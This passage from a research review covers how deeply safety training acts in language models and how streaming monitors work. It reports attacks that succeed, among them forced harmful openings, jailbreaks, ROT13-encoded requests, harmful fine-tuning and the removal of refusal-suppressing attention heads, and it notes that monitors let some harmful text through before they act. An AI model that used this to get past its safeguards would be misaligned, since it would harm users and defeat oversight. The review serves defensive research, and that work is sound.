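A model can also become safer deep into a reply without training on recoveries. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed only how DPO presents its pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training other developers had removed. They had the model answer each request and counted a pair as easy if that answer was already closer in meaning to the safe reply than to the unsafe one.

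Training then ran in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. Within each stage, the pool of pairs gradually grew to include harder ones. DPO normally measures a model's changes against a fixed reference model, but here the model from each stage became the reference for the next.

To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe replies and computed the suppression at each token position $t$:

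$$\delta(t)=\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(t)}{p_{\text{after}}(t)}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{after}}(t)$ are the model's probabilities for the unsafe reply's token at that position before and after safety training, given the request and the reply up to that point. A positive value means training made the unsafe token less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If the logarithms are natural, training divided a typical token's probability by about 27 with standard DPO and 8,100 with the curriculum.

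Averaged over the three models, the curriculum also reduced harmful responses to unfamiliar test prompts from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9%, and the success rate across five kinds of attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest's harmless but risky-looking prompts stayed between 0% and 1.1%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower with the curriculum than with standard DPO.

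Of these remedies, this one comes closest to controlling details, because it makes unsafe text less likely at almost every position. But suppression measures the probability of one particular text, so a model can make that wording thousands of times less likely and still express the same harmful content in other words. After forced openings of 20 tokens, the curriculum-trained models still produced harmful replies in 15.3% to 29.1% of cases, depending on the model. Suppression also rose at the opening, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the later tokens.

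### Protecting the opening and repeating it

If safety depends so much on the opening, a developer can instead make the opening harder to change. Later fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that restricts changes to the first five tokens of a reply and leaves the others nearly free. It multiplies the usual training push at token $t$ by

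$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safety-trained model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being fine-tuned, and both condition on the prompt and the reply so far. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. Suppose that fine-tuning has already made a token ten times as likely as it was. At the third token, the weight has fallen to 0.02 and learning nearly stops. At the fiftieth, the weight is still 0.89.

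After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 88.9% of test requests. With the restriction, it did so for 4.6%. The restriction reduced performance only slightly on most harmless tasks, though it lowered Llama's accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 41.7% to 37.4%. This control acts almost entirely on the plan. It preserves the decision to refuse, but has no obvious benefit once a reply has begun to comply.

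*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make a model decide again, while it is writing a reply, whether to refuse. Chat software places a short marker, the assistant header, before each of the model's replies, and safety training has taught the model to decide just after this marker whether to refuse. In one version of the method, the software pauses the reply at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, copies the conversation so far and adds the header to the end of the copy. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, as if it were starting a new reply. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

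The other version uses a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the model's activations at the inserted header instead of generating a new opening. It stops the reply if the activations indicate harm. Just after the prompt, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the reply grew longer, they became easier to separate at an inserted header, but not at the last word of the reply. Across several model families, probes at the header were more than 99.5% accurate.

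On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with recovery training. They started replies with 500 tokens of harmful text, far more than the 100 on which recovery training had practised:

| Control | Refusals after a 500-token harmful start, across four test sets | Refusals or false alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
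| Inserted header, new opening | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Inserted header, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The XSTest figures for the two header methods include only the checks' false alarms. Neither method changes Gemma itself, so Gemma's own refusals of harmless prompts would remain. Recovery training raised over-refusal on Llama-2 but not on Gemma.

The probe's near-perfect score may also be partly due to its training data. Its harmful training examples and the harmful openings in this test both came from a jailbroken GPT model, so it might have learned features of that model's style. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked when adversarial prompts led Gemma to write the harmful text itself, reducing the average success rate of four such attacks from over 50% to 2%. Recovery training gave little protection against one of these attacks, which succeeded 94% of the time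 on the recovery-trained model, compared with 92% on the original.

Any-Depth Alignment also held up better after further fine-tuning. The recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate following a 100-token harmful start fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps of harmless instruction training. With the probe, the refusal rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps.

The version that generates a new opening gives the model repeated chances to make the decision it normally makes at the start, each time with more of the reply as evidence, but adds no control over wording. Its success therefore depends on how well the model already refuses, and it did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training. The probe still worked on that model, but it requires access to the activations, which some commercial services do not provide. With either version, some harmful text can reach the user before the next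 check.

### Deciding before the reply begins

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for stopping attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The method still puts the decision to comply or refuse at the start, but changes its form. The model first writes a line assessing what the user is trying to do and whether helping could cause real harm, then its decision, then the reply. The assessment works like a very short reasoning trace.

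They trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on the last turn of each conversation, where the attacker asks for the harmful content. In one version, the model earns 1 point if its written decision is to refuse in a conversation built from a harmful request, or to comply in a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. It must also write a reply, because otherwise it could earn the point by writing only "refuse". In the other version, a separate classifier judges the reply, and the model has a third option of redirecting the user to something safe.

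| Model and training | Safe replies, average of five test sets | Safe replies to human-written attacks | XSTest over-refusal | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 6.20 |
| Llama, decision reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 5.86 |
| Llama, classifier reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 6.08 |
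| Qwen3, decision reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 7.36 |
| Qwen3, classifier reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 6.96 |

The large improvement in safety comes with many more refusals of harmless requests. Over-refusal on XSTest at least doubled in every case. On a second set of harmless prompts that look risky, it rose from 30.0% to at least 50.0% on Llama and from 15.6% to at least 42.6% on Qwen3. Some competing methods had a similar drawback. On Llama, the strongest of them reached 86.3% average safety with 16.8% over-refusal on XSTest. Relying on a single early decision probably contributes to over-refusal, since a model that misjudges a harmless request at that point refuses all of it.

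Several experiments indicate that the commitment moved to the decision line. Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the same model before that training, given the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Removing the decision line did more damage than any other change they tried. Safety against human-written attacks fell below that of the original Llama, even though the model still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests.

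The researchers also replaced the model's decision with their own. When they wrote "refuse", even the untrained models always replied safely. When they wrote "comply", the untrained models' safety collapsed, but the trained models remained much safer, and one of the trained Llama versions was about as safe as when it decided for itself. If the written decision alone controlled the reply, the trained models' safety would have collapsed too, so the training had also changed how these models write the reply.

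That extra protection was limited. In a final test, Ma and colleagues forced the decision to refuse and then started the reply with part of a harmful answer. In the untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the safety. The trained Llama models resisted short harmful openings and weakened gradually as the openings grew longer, while the trained Qwen3 models did little better than the untrained ones. ShallowDefend is designed for attackers who control only the user's messages, so this case is outside its scope. A service that lets customers write part of the model's reply would still need a control that acts after the decision.

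## Does controlling a model's written reasoning make its answer safer?

A model trained with ShallowDefend writes one line of assessment before it decides whether to comply. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, so it can work out what a request is for, recall a rule that applies and change its approach. If models use their written reasoning this way, developers could make answers safer by controlling it.

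OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason about safety rules in the hope that this would make their answers safer. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), earlier models failed partly because they had to respond immediately and partly because they had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples instead of reading them.

Deliberative alignment starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. The developers give it requests together with the relevant rules, record its reasoning and answers, and keep the good ones. They then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them without being shown them. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules.

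In OpenAI's example, a user who wants to avoid the police asks how to take untraceable payments for an adult website. The user encodes the request by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In its written reasoning, the o1 model decodes the message, works out that the user is trying to get around the rules, and concludes that it must refuse. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models at the time, and also refused fewer harmless prompts. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show that reasoning about rules caused the improvement.

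### How early does the model commit?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for deliberation in four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreak attempts, and several thousand harmless prompts that look risky. A vote among four safety classifiers determined whether each final answer counted as a refusal.

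They first trained a linear probe to predict that vote from the model's activations at the first token of the trace. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer, was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. Guessing gives 0.5. The first token's text predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations. Probes at earlier positions did poorly over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

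As with the rhyming couplets, successful prediction does not prove that the model has decided. Some prompts are so blatantly harmful that a model nearly always refuses them, and a probe that detected blatancy would predict those refusals too. The next test therefore worked on the traces themselves. Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. They then computed the continuation variance:

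$$V(B)=\mathbb{E}_m\big[4\,q_{m,B}\,(1-q_{m,B})\big]$$

Here $q_{m,B}$ is the share of the eight answers that refuse when the model is given the first $B$% of trace $m$, and $\mathbb{E}_m$ averages over traces. The variance is 0 if all eight answers agree and would average 0.875 if every answer were a coin toss. In all four models, it was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts.

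An average of 0.2 could mean that about 94% of the answers from each cut agree, or that both outcomes are equally likely at 23% of the cuts and the outcome is certain at the rest. Either way, the first fifth of the trace determines most outcomes. But the measure only compares answers from the same cut, so a trace that gave eight refusals at the 20% cut and eight compliant answers at the 80% cut would score 0 at both.

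A third experiment compared different points in the same trace. Three frontier models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one change of stance. For each change, Ri and colleagues cut the trace just before and just after it, sampled 100 answers from each cut, and computed

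$$\Delta=s\,(q_{\text{after}}-q_{\text{before}})$$

where $q$ is the share of refusals and $s$ is $+1$ for a change towards refusal and $-1$ for a change towards compliance. Suppose a trace leans towards refusal and 98 of 100 answers refuse. The model then writes "But the user may be a novelist", after which 97 of 100 still refuse. The text has changed its stance, but $\Delta$ is only 0.01.

Between 71% and 92% of real changes of stance had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. Of the changes that did have an effect, 87% to 98% moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

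Ri and colleagues also switched the reasoning off. The majority outcome over 32 answers stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. Where the outcome changed, reasoning did not improve any model on both harmful and harmless prompts. It generally made Qwen3, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 comply more with both, and made GPT-OSS refuse more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

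The early part of the trace still has some influence. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) applied deliberative alignment to six small open models, using traces from seven reasoning models as examples, and then sampled eight responses per harmful prompt. Many prompts that had drawn an unsafe response in a single attempt drew safe ones more than half the time. So new attempts at the same prompt often end differently, whereas answers that share the first fifth of a trace mostly agree. If both patterns hold in the same model, the model commits to a safe or unsafe answer early in the trace, not entirely before the trace begins.

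Pathmanathan and Huang also found that when a trained model gave an unsafe response, its activations stayed closer to those of the model before safety training than when it gave a safe one. They therefore picked, from the eight responses, the one for which the two models' activations differed most. This reduced the attack success rate by about a third on average, but lowered maths scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%.

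### Adding text to the trace, or training on better traces

A developer can insert safety text into the model's reasoning trace while the model is running. SafePath, in its simplest form, starts every trace with "Let's think about safety first". The developer can also train the model to write different traces. STAR-1 fine-tunes on 1,000 example traces that reason from safety policies. ThinkSafe fine-tunes on safe traces the model wrote itself. RAPO uses reinforcement learning to match the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request.

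Ri and colleagues tested three controls of the first kind and six of the second. They deliberately chose harmful prompts that still get past these models and harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. The last column of this selection from their results adds the two error rates:

| Model | Control | Attack success | Over-refusal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | None | 70.6% | 21.2% | 91.8 |
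| Olmo-3-7B | SafePath | 30.7% | 49.1% | 79.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | RAPO | 17.7% | 49.9% | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 75.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | None | 47.3% | 38.5% | 85.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | SafePath | 31.9% | 71.9% | 103.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 26.5% | 44.9% | 71.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 86.5 |

No control in the table improved both rates. Their sum is a rough check on judgement, because a model that refused at random would have rates adding up to 100. By that standard, SafePath helped Olmo-3 somewhat, and RAPO helped it more at almost the same over-refusal rate. Phi-4 with SafePath did slightly worse than random refusal. But a lower sum doesn't prove that a model has become better at judging requests. Qwen3 answered nearly everything at first, and it may already have been able to tell many harmful prompts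 from harmless ones without acting on the difference.

SafePath's sentence seems to work more like a forced opening than the start of a deliberation, which is what it was meant to be. In Olmo-3, it reduced the number of stance changes that affected the answer from 0.19 to 0.03 per trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the full sentence isn't necessary. They forced two distilled DeepSeek models, which had learned to reason from a larger model's traces, to begin their traces with the single word "Safety". On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, this cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. SafePath's sentence lowered the rates less, to 10.5% and 24.6%. A single word contains no argument, so it probably helps by changing the plan at the start.

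The token's position also mattered a great deal. Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token, a list of 4,096 numbers with no corresponding word, to make the 8-billion-parameter model safer. At the start of the trace, it reduced attack success to 2.2%. With another token, trained the same way for the front of the user's prompt, attack success was 41.9%, slightly higher than with no token. The token at the start of the trace raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 11.6%. It also protected less well against jailbreaks, reducing attack success on the WildJailbreak test set only from 50.8% to 23.2%.

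### The refusal cliff

Other evidence places the failure at the end of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to estimate how likely a model was to refuse, and applied it at every token of the prompt and trace. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score rose as the model processed a harmful request, stayed high through most of the trace, then collapsed at the last few tokens, which close the trace just before the answer. The researchers called this drop the refusal cliff. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models, which were better aligned, showed little or no cliff.

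The closing tokens are nearly the same in every trace, so a sudden change there must come from information carried over from earlier text. Attention heads, small components in each layer, carry that information. Yin and colleagues isolated each head's contribution at the cliff and ran it through the probe. Most heads had little effect, but a few strongly suppressed refusal. Switching off the 3% of heads that suppressed it most brought the attack success rate below 10%.

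Yin and colleagues don't recommend removing attention heads as a working defence. A single head can serve several purposes, so removing it may damage unrelated abilities, and other parts of the model can compensate for the loss. Removing too many heads can make the output collapse.

Their practical remedy uses the cliff to choose training data. For each example, they subtract the final refusal score from the highest score reached during the trace. If the score peaks at 0.9 and ends at 0.2, the difference is 0.7. They then fine-tune only on the examples with the largest differences, where the model seems to recognise the problem but fails to act on it. The results for two distilled DeepSeek models were:

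| Safety training | Attack success on JailbreakBench (8B / 7B) | Attack success on WildJailbreak (8B / 7B) | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (8B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| 700 examples with the largest cliffs | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

The 700 examples gave most of the protection and did less damage to general knowledge, as measured by MMLU-Pro. The comparison does not include over-refusal, so some of the safety gain may have come from the model refusing more requests overall.

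### Do the two findings conflict?

If a model commits in the first fifth of its trace, it seems odd that its activations point to refusal until the last few tokens. The most likely explanation is that the two probes measure different things.

Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers from ordinary conversations. A probe could separate these perfectly by detecting harmful topics, without any information about what the model will do. Ri and colleagues labelled every example by the model's actual answer and also scored their probe on harmful prompts alone, where detecting a harmful topic helps little because every prompt has one. The long plateau before the cliff may therefore show that the model recognises harm, while the first-token probe comes closer to measuring its decision.

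Other work supports this distinction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model's activations in one direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them in another tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of harm. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a small test on medical requests, 14 of which the model refused. While the model was reading those 14, signs of safety concern appeared in 11 and signs of refusal in only 5, but signs of refusal appeared in all 14 answers. Reading 20 harmless requests produced no signs of concern. In six other cases, the same signs of concern appeared, but signs of refusal never did and the model complied.

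*First Token Matters* is a more direct check, because it covers two of the models in which Yin and colleagues found a cliff. Yang and colleagues used internal directions that they had tested by steering, confirming that moving activations along them changed how often the models refused. Compared with ordinary chat models from the same families, the refusal signal dropped at the first generated token, sharply in the 8-billion-parameter model and slightly in the 7-billion one. If the refusal signal has weakened by then, a high score in the middle of the trace is more likely to reflect recognition of harm.

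Differences between the models also explain part of the disagreement. Two of the four main models in the first-token study came from the Phi and Qwen3 families, which showed little or no cliff. Both studies included the distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In that model, Ri and colleagues found that the activations behind refusals and compliant answers were far apart at the first token, closer together in the middle of the trace and far apart again at the end.

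The cliff itself is harder to explain away, since switching off attention heads changed the models' answers. But this doesn't show when the models committed to an answer, because removing components that oppose refusal could produce more refusals even if the model would otherwise have committed much earlier. Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the trace short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common, which agrees with the finding that reasoning made three of the four other models more compliant. At least in these models, letting the reasoning run longer does not make the answer safer.

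### Evidence that trace-level controls help

The trace does have some effect on safety, however. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the written trace helps keep a refusal in place in one 8-billion-parameter model. Training on safety traces can also produce much better results than those in the defence table above.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built training data by giving a model harmful prompts and telling it that they were harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the reasoning traces and answers that a safety classifier accepted, removed the instruction to refuse, and fine-tuned the model on these examples together with its normal answers to harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, harmful responses to WildJailbreak fell from 38.4% to 7.4%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests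 rose from 76.1% to 78.4%.

In the table above, the same method on the same base model left attack success at 30.9% and raised over-refusal to 44.6%. The harmless prompts there were harder, and the scoring was stricter because Ri and colleagues counted any compliance with a harmful prompt, while Lee and colleagues counted harmful responses. The training also made one pass through the data instead of three and changed more of the model's weights. ThinkSafe's low over-refusal on XSTest therefore may not hold for prompts that look more dangerous.

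Results for the trained version of SafePath vary even more. On the distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Yang and colleagues found that this version cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 50.8% to 0.8% and raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 74.8%. Lee and colleagues found almost no effect on either test. When two attempts at the same method differ this much, a single study's ranking of these controls is weak evidence.

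Lee and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning in their training examples mattered, by removing the traces from the refusals and leaving everything else unchanged. The average of four error rates, three for harmful responses and one for over-refusal, rose from 29.5% to 44.4% on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.1% to 33.7% on an 8-billion-parameter model. It fell slightly on the smallest Qwen3 model. Safety traces are therefore usually useful as training material. This is compatible with early commitment, because training on reasoned refusals could improve the model's initial decision. In the first-token study, ThinkSafe left that early signal intact and reduced the number of stance changes.

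A control can also act on the trace without relying on the model's own judgement. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, check every reasoning step as the model writes it. The score for step $t_i$ combines a search for sensitive words, a small model that reads the step's meaning, and a check of the step in context:

$$S(t_i)=0.3\,S_{\text{lex}}(t_i)+0.5\,S_{\text{sem}}(t_i)+0.2\,S_{\text{policy}}(t_i)$$

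A score of 1 means fully safe. If a step scores below a threshold, the system stops the reasoning. For borderline steps, it generates and scores several paraphrases. If the scores vary widely, the original wording may obscure a problem, so the system rewrites the step.

On Qwen3-8B, SFCoT reduced successful attacks from 115 to 24 out of 195 (58.97% to 12.31%). With a filter on the finished answer, 88 succeeded. When Pan and colleagues cut off suspicious steps instead of rewriting them, 27 succeeded, only three more than with rewriting. Stopping the reasoning therefore provides nearly all of the safety, as one would expect if the model has often committed by the time it writes a suspicious step. Rewriting mainly preserves quality, which a language model rated 4.6 out of 5 with rewriting and 2.1 with cutting off.

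The checks reduce performance even on harmless tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell from 89.8% to 82.7%, and the average over three general tests fell from 78.8% to 71.9%. Pan and colleagues suggest that some test prompts contain safety risks, but that can hardly explain a seven-point drop in school maths.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, agree that reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model was going to give anyway, and try to make the model deliberate instead. In four open models, reasoning traces rarely explored a harmful reading of a harmful prompt, and when they did, the answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, to explore the harmful reading and still answer safely. In theory, a model that can do this doesn't need to refuse at the first sign of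 danger, so it should refuse fewer harmless prompts.

On harmful prompts, SEAR receives the rewards $r_h(z)$ for the harmfulness of its trace $z$, capped at 0.3, and $r_s(y)$ for the safety of its answer $y$. Kim and Kumar first applied the sum to every token. The traces became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those harmless prompts became less helpful. When they left out attempts whose answers were already safe, the traces became less harmful, because safe traces and safe answers tended to occur together. Training worked once they applied $r_h$ only to the trace tokens and $r_s$ only to the answer tokens.

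SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts, and a model trained the same way but with only the answer reward scored 0.892. The measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, which favors models with uneven rates, so a model that refuses everything still gets 0.71. In another test, Kim and Kumar replaced the start of the trace with harmful reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for answer-only training and 0.61 for Qwen3-1.7B.

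SEAR shows that training can make a harmful trace less likely to lead to a harmful answer, though it works only modestly better than training on answers alone. The trained model's traces would be unsafe to show to users, and a step-by-step checker such as SFCoT would probably block many of them. A developer who wants to filter traces therefore has a reason not to train a model this way.

### Requests that need more reasoning

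The evidence against deliberation comes from open-weight models of moderate size. The largest that Ri and colleagues examined had 32 billion parameters, and they compared only its activations, without repeating the tests on cut traces. They measured only refusal and compliance, not harms such as deception, factual errors and leaks of private information. These experiments can't show whether the much larger models at leading companies deliberate more.

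The difficulty of the request may matter as much as the size of the model. Ri and colleagues cite work on ordinary reasoning problems in which probes could often predict the final answer from the first few tokens for easy questions, but much less often for hard ones. Many harmful requests are easy in this sense, because the model can recognise the harm while reading the prompt. OpenAI's encoded request is harder, because o1 had to decode the message before judging it. Requests like that would be a better test of deliberative alignment.

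## What can a control do while the text is being written?

Some requests are hard to judge in advance because the evidence of harm appears only as the model writes the answer. A control can act during the writing by stopping the reply, rewinding it, influencing the next token or blacking out some of the words. Any-Depth Alignment made the model reconsider its decision to comply partway through the answer, and SFCoT checked reasoning steps as they appeared. Most controls of this kind judge the words of the answer.

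### Stopping a reply early

An ordinary moderation model reads finished replies, so a chat service must either delay every answer until the model decides or risk showing harmful text first. *PGuard* (2026) points out that a decision made after generation cannot undo what a user has already seen. A streaming monitor therefore judges the reply while it is still being written.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built the Streaming Content Monitor. To get training examples with labels on individual words, they first had a language model mark each sentence of a reply as harmful or harmless. They discarded replies whose sentence labels contradicted the label of the whole reply, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful. The resulting dataset, FineHarm, has 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Only about a third of the words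 in its harmful replies are labelled harmful.

The monitor reads the prompt and the text so far, and gives each new token a harmfulness score $c_i$ between 0 and 1. During training, a second scorer reads the complete reply and gives it a score $c_{\text{full}}$. One part of the training loss ties the two together:

$$L_{\text{logic}}=-\log\big(1-c_{\text{full}}+c_{\text{full}}\max_i c_i\big)$$

If the complete reply scores 0.9, this loss is 1.66 when no token scores above 0.1 and 0.09 when the highest token score is 0.9. Training therefore pushes the token scores to reflect the harmfulness of the whole reply, including the part that comes later. In use, the monitor runs without the second scorer and stops the reply once it has judged $k$ tokens harmful.

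Li, Sheng and colleagues compared their monitor with an ordinary detector, both built on a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Detector | Text it reads | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Complete reply | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary | Reply so far, at every token | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Reply so far, at every token | 97.2% | 2.3% |

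The ordinary detector did badly on partial text because it was trained only on complete replies. The test and training replies came from the same dataset, so the monitor would probably do worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

On average, the monitor needed to read the first 18% of a harmful reply before stopping it. Harmful replies in FineHarm average about 416 words, so this is roughly 75 words, enough to include the first step of a set of instructions. With a lower $k$, the monitor would stop replies sooner but raise more false alarms. Raising $k$ increased the share of flagged replies that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%.

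The main trade-off for any streaming monitor is between acting early and having enough evidence. A short piece of text gives little evidence, especially before the reply's outcome is settled, but by the time the evidence is clear, the user may have read the harmful part. According to *FreoStream* (2026), monitors commonly block sensitive but harmless replies and become less reliable against jailbreaks because they can't see the text still to come.

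### Holding text back and rewinding it

A service can ease this trade-off by showing text slightly later than the model writes it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that holds each sentence in a buffer and releases it only after checking it. The monitor checks whole sentences because judging fragments as small as single tokens makes its decisions unstable.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, use the hidden text to repair the reply as well as check it. Their method works as follows:

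1. The software hides the latest $b$ tokens from the user.
2. Each time the model has written another $b/2$ tokens, a separate guard model reads the request and the whole reply so far, including the hidden part.
3. If the guard model finds harm, the software deletes the hidden tokens and returns the language model to its state before it wrote them.
4. The language model writes a short criticism of its own reply, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the buffer, and the reply continues from there.

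The software can repeat the repair up to a set number of times. Hu, Huang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a 40-token buffer and at most five repairs. Without any control, 12.28% of replies were harmful. The results depended on what the model wrote after rewinding:

| Text written after rewinding | Harmful replies | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
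| A fresh attempt | 10.06% | 58.3% | 66 |
| The apology, then a fresh attempt | 6.09% | 55.2% | 54 |
| The full self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0% | 57 |

Fresh attempts alone removed less than a fifth of the harmful replies. The theory of commitment offers a likely explanation. If the critical window came more than 40 tokens earlier, the model has already committed to a harmful answer when it restarts. The self-criticism adds text that the model would not otherwise have written, which can change the plan. CARE therefore detects harm in the details of a reply and repairs the reply by changing its plan.

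Larger buffers also helped more than extra attempts. With a 20-token buffer, the rate of harmful replies levelled off at around 4.5% as attempts increased. With larger buffers and a single attempt, the rate fell to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. A larger buffer rewinds the reply further, so it is more likely to reach a point before the commitment.

Intervening only when the guard model detects harm also protects harmless replies. Hu, Huang and colleagues tried contrastive decoding, which lowers the scores of tokens that an unsafe model favours. Applying it at full strength to every token left 6.55% of replies harmful and reduced the win rate almost to zero. Applying it only after rewinding left 4.57% harmful, with a win rate of 49.6%.

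Buffering delays the output. At 50 tokens a second, an average wait of 57 tokens is a little over a second. The buffer can also block only the text it still holds. If harmful text began 60 tokens ago and the buffer holds 40 tokens, the user has already seen the first 20.

### Filtering a token for where it leads

A monitor can act sooner if it predicts harm that has not appeared yet. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor called StreamGuard to do this. For every partial reply to an unsafe prompt, four language models wrote four continuations each, and a safety classifier scored all 16. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions, but they should get a high risk score because most of their continuations would score high.

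The largest version of StreamGuard intervened by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of 813 harmful replies and missed 4.9% entirely. A similar monitor trained to detect harm already present in the text intervened by that point in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless replies that share wording with dangerous requests. The monitors tested took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

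This was a weak test of forecasting, because the harmful sentence came first in 91% of the replies. It also counted an intervention as on time even if the user had already seen that whole sentence. Training on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average raised on-time interventions to 95.1% but also raised false alarms to 6.8%.

A forecast can also help choose the next token. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define $r(x,y)$ as 1 if the complete reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is safe and 0 if it isn't. The value function is the expected safety of the complete reply, given the first $t$ tokens:

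$$V(x,y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1:T}\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=P_\pi\big(r(x,y)=1\mid x,y_{1:t}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the unchanged model, which writes the remaining tokens up to position $T$. The filter allows a candidate token $w$ only if the value after adding it to the text so far, $h$, is at least a threshold $c$:

$$\pi_c(w\mid x,h)=\begin{cases}\pi(w\mid x,h)/Z & \text{if } V(x,hw)\ge c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

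$Z$ is the total probability of the tokens that pass, so those tokens keep their relative probabilities.

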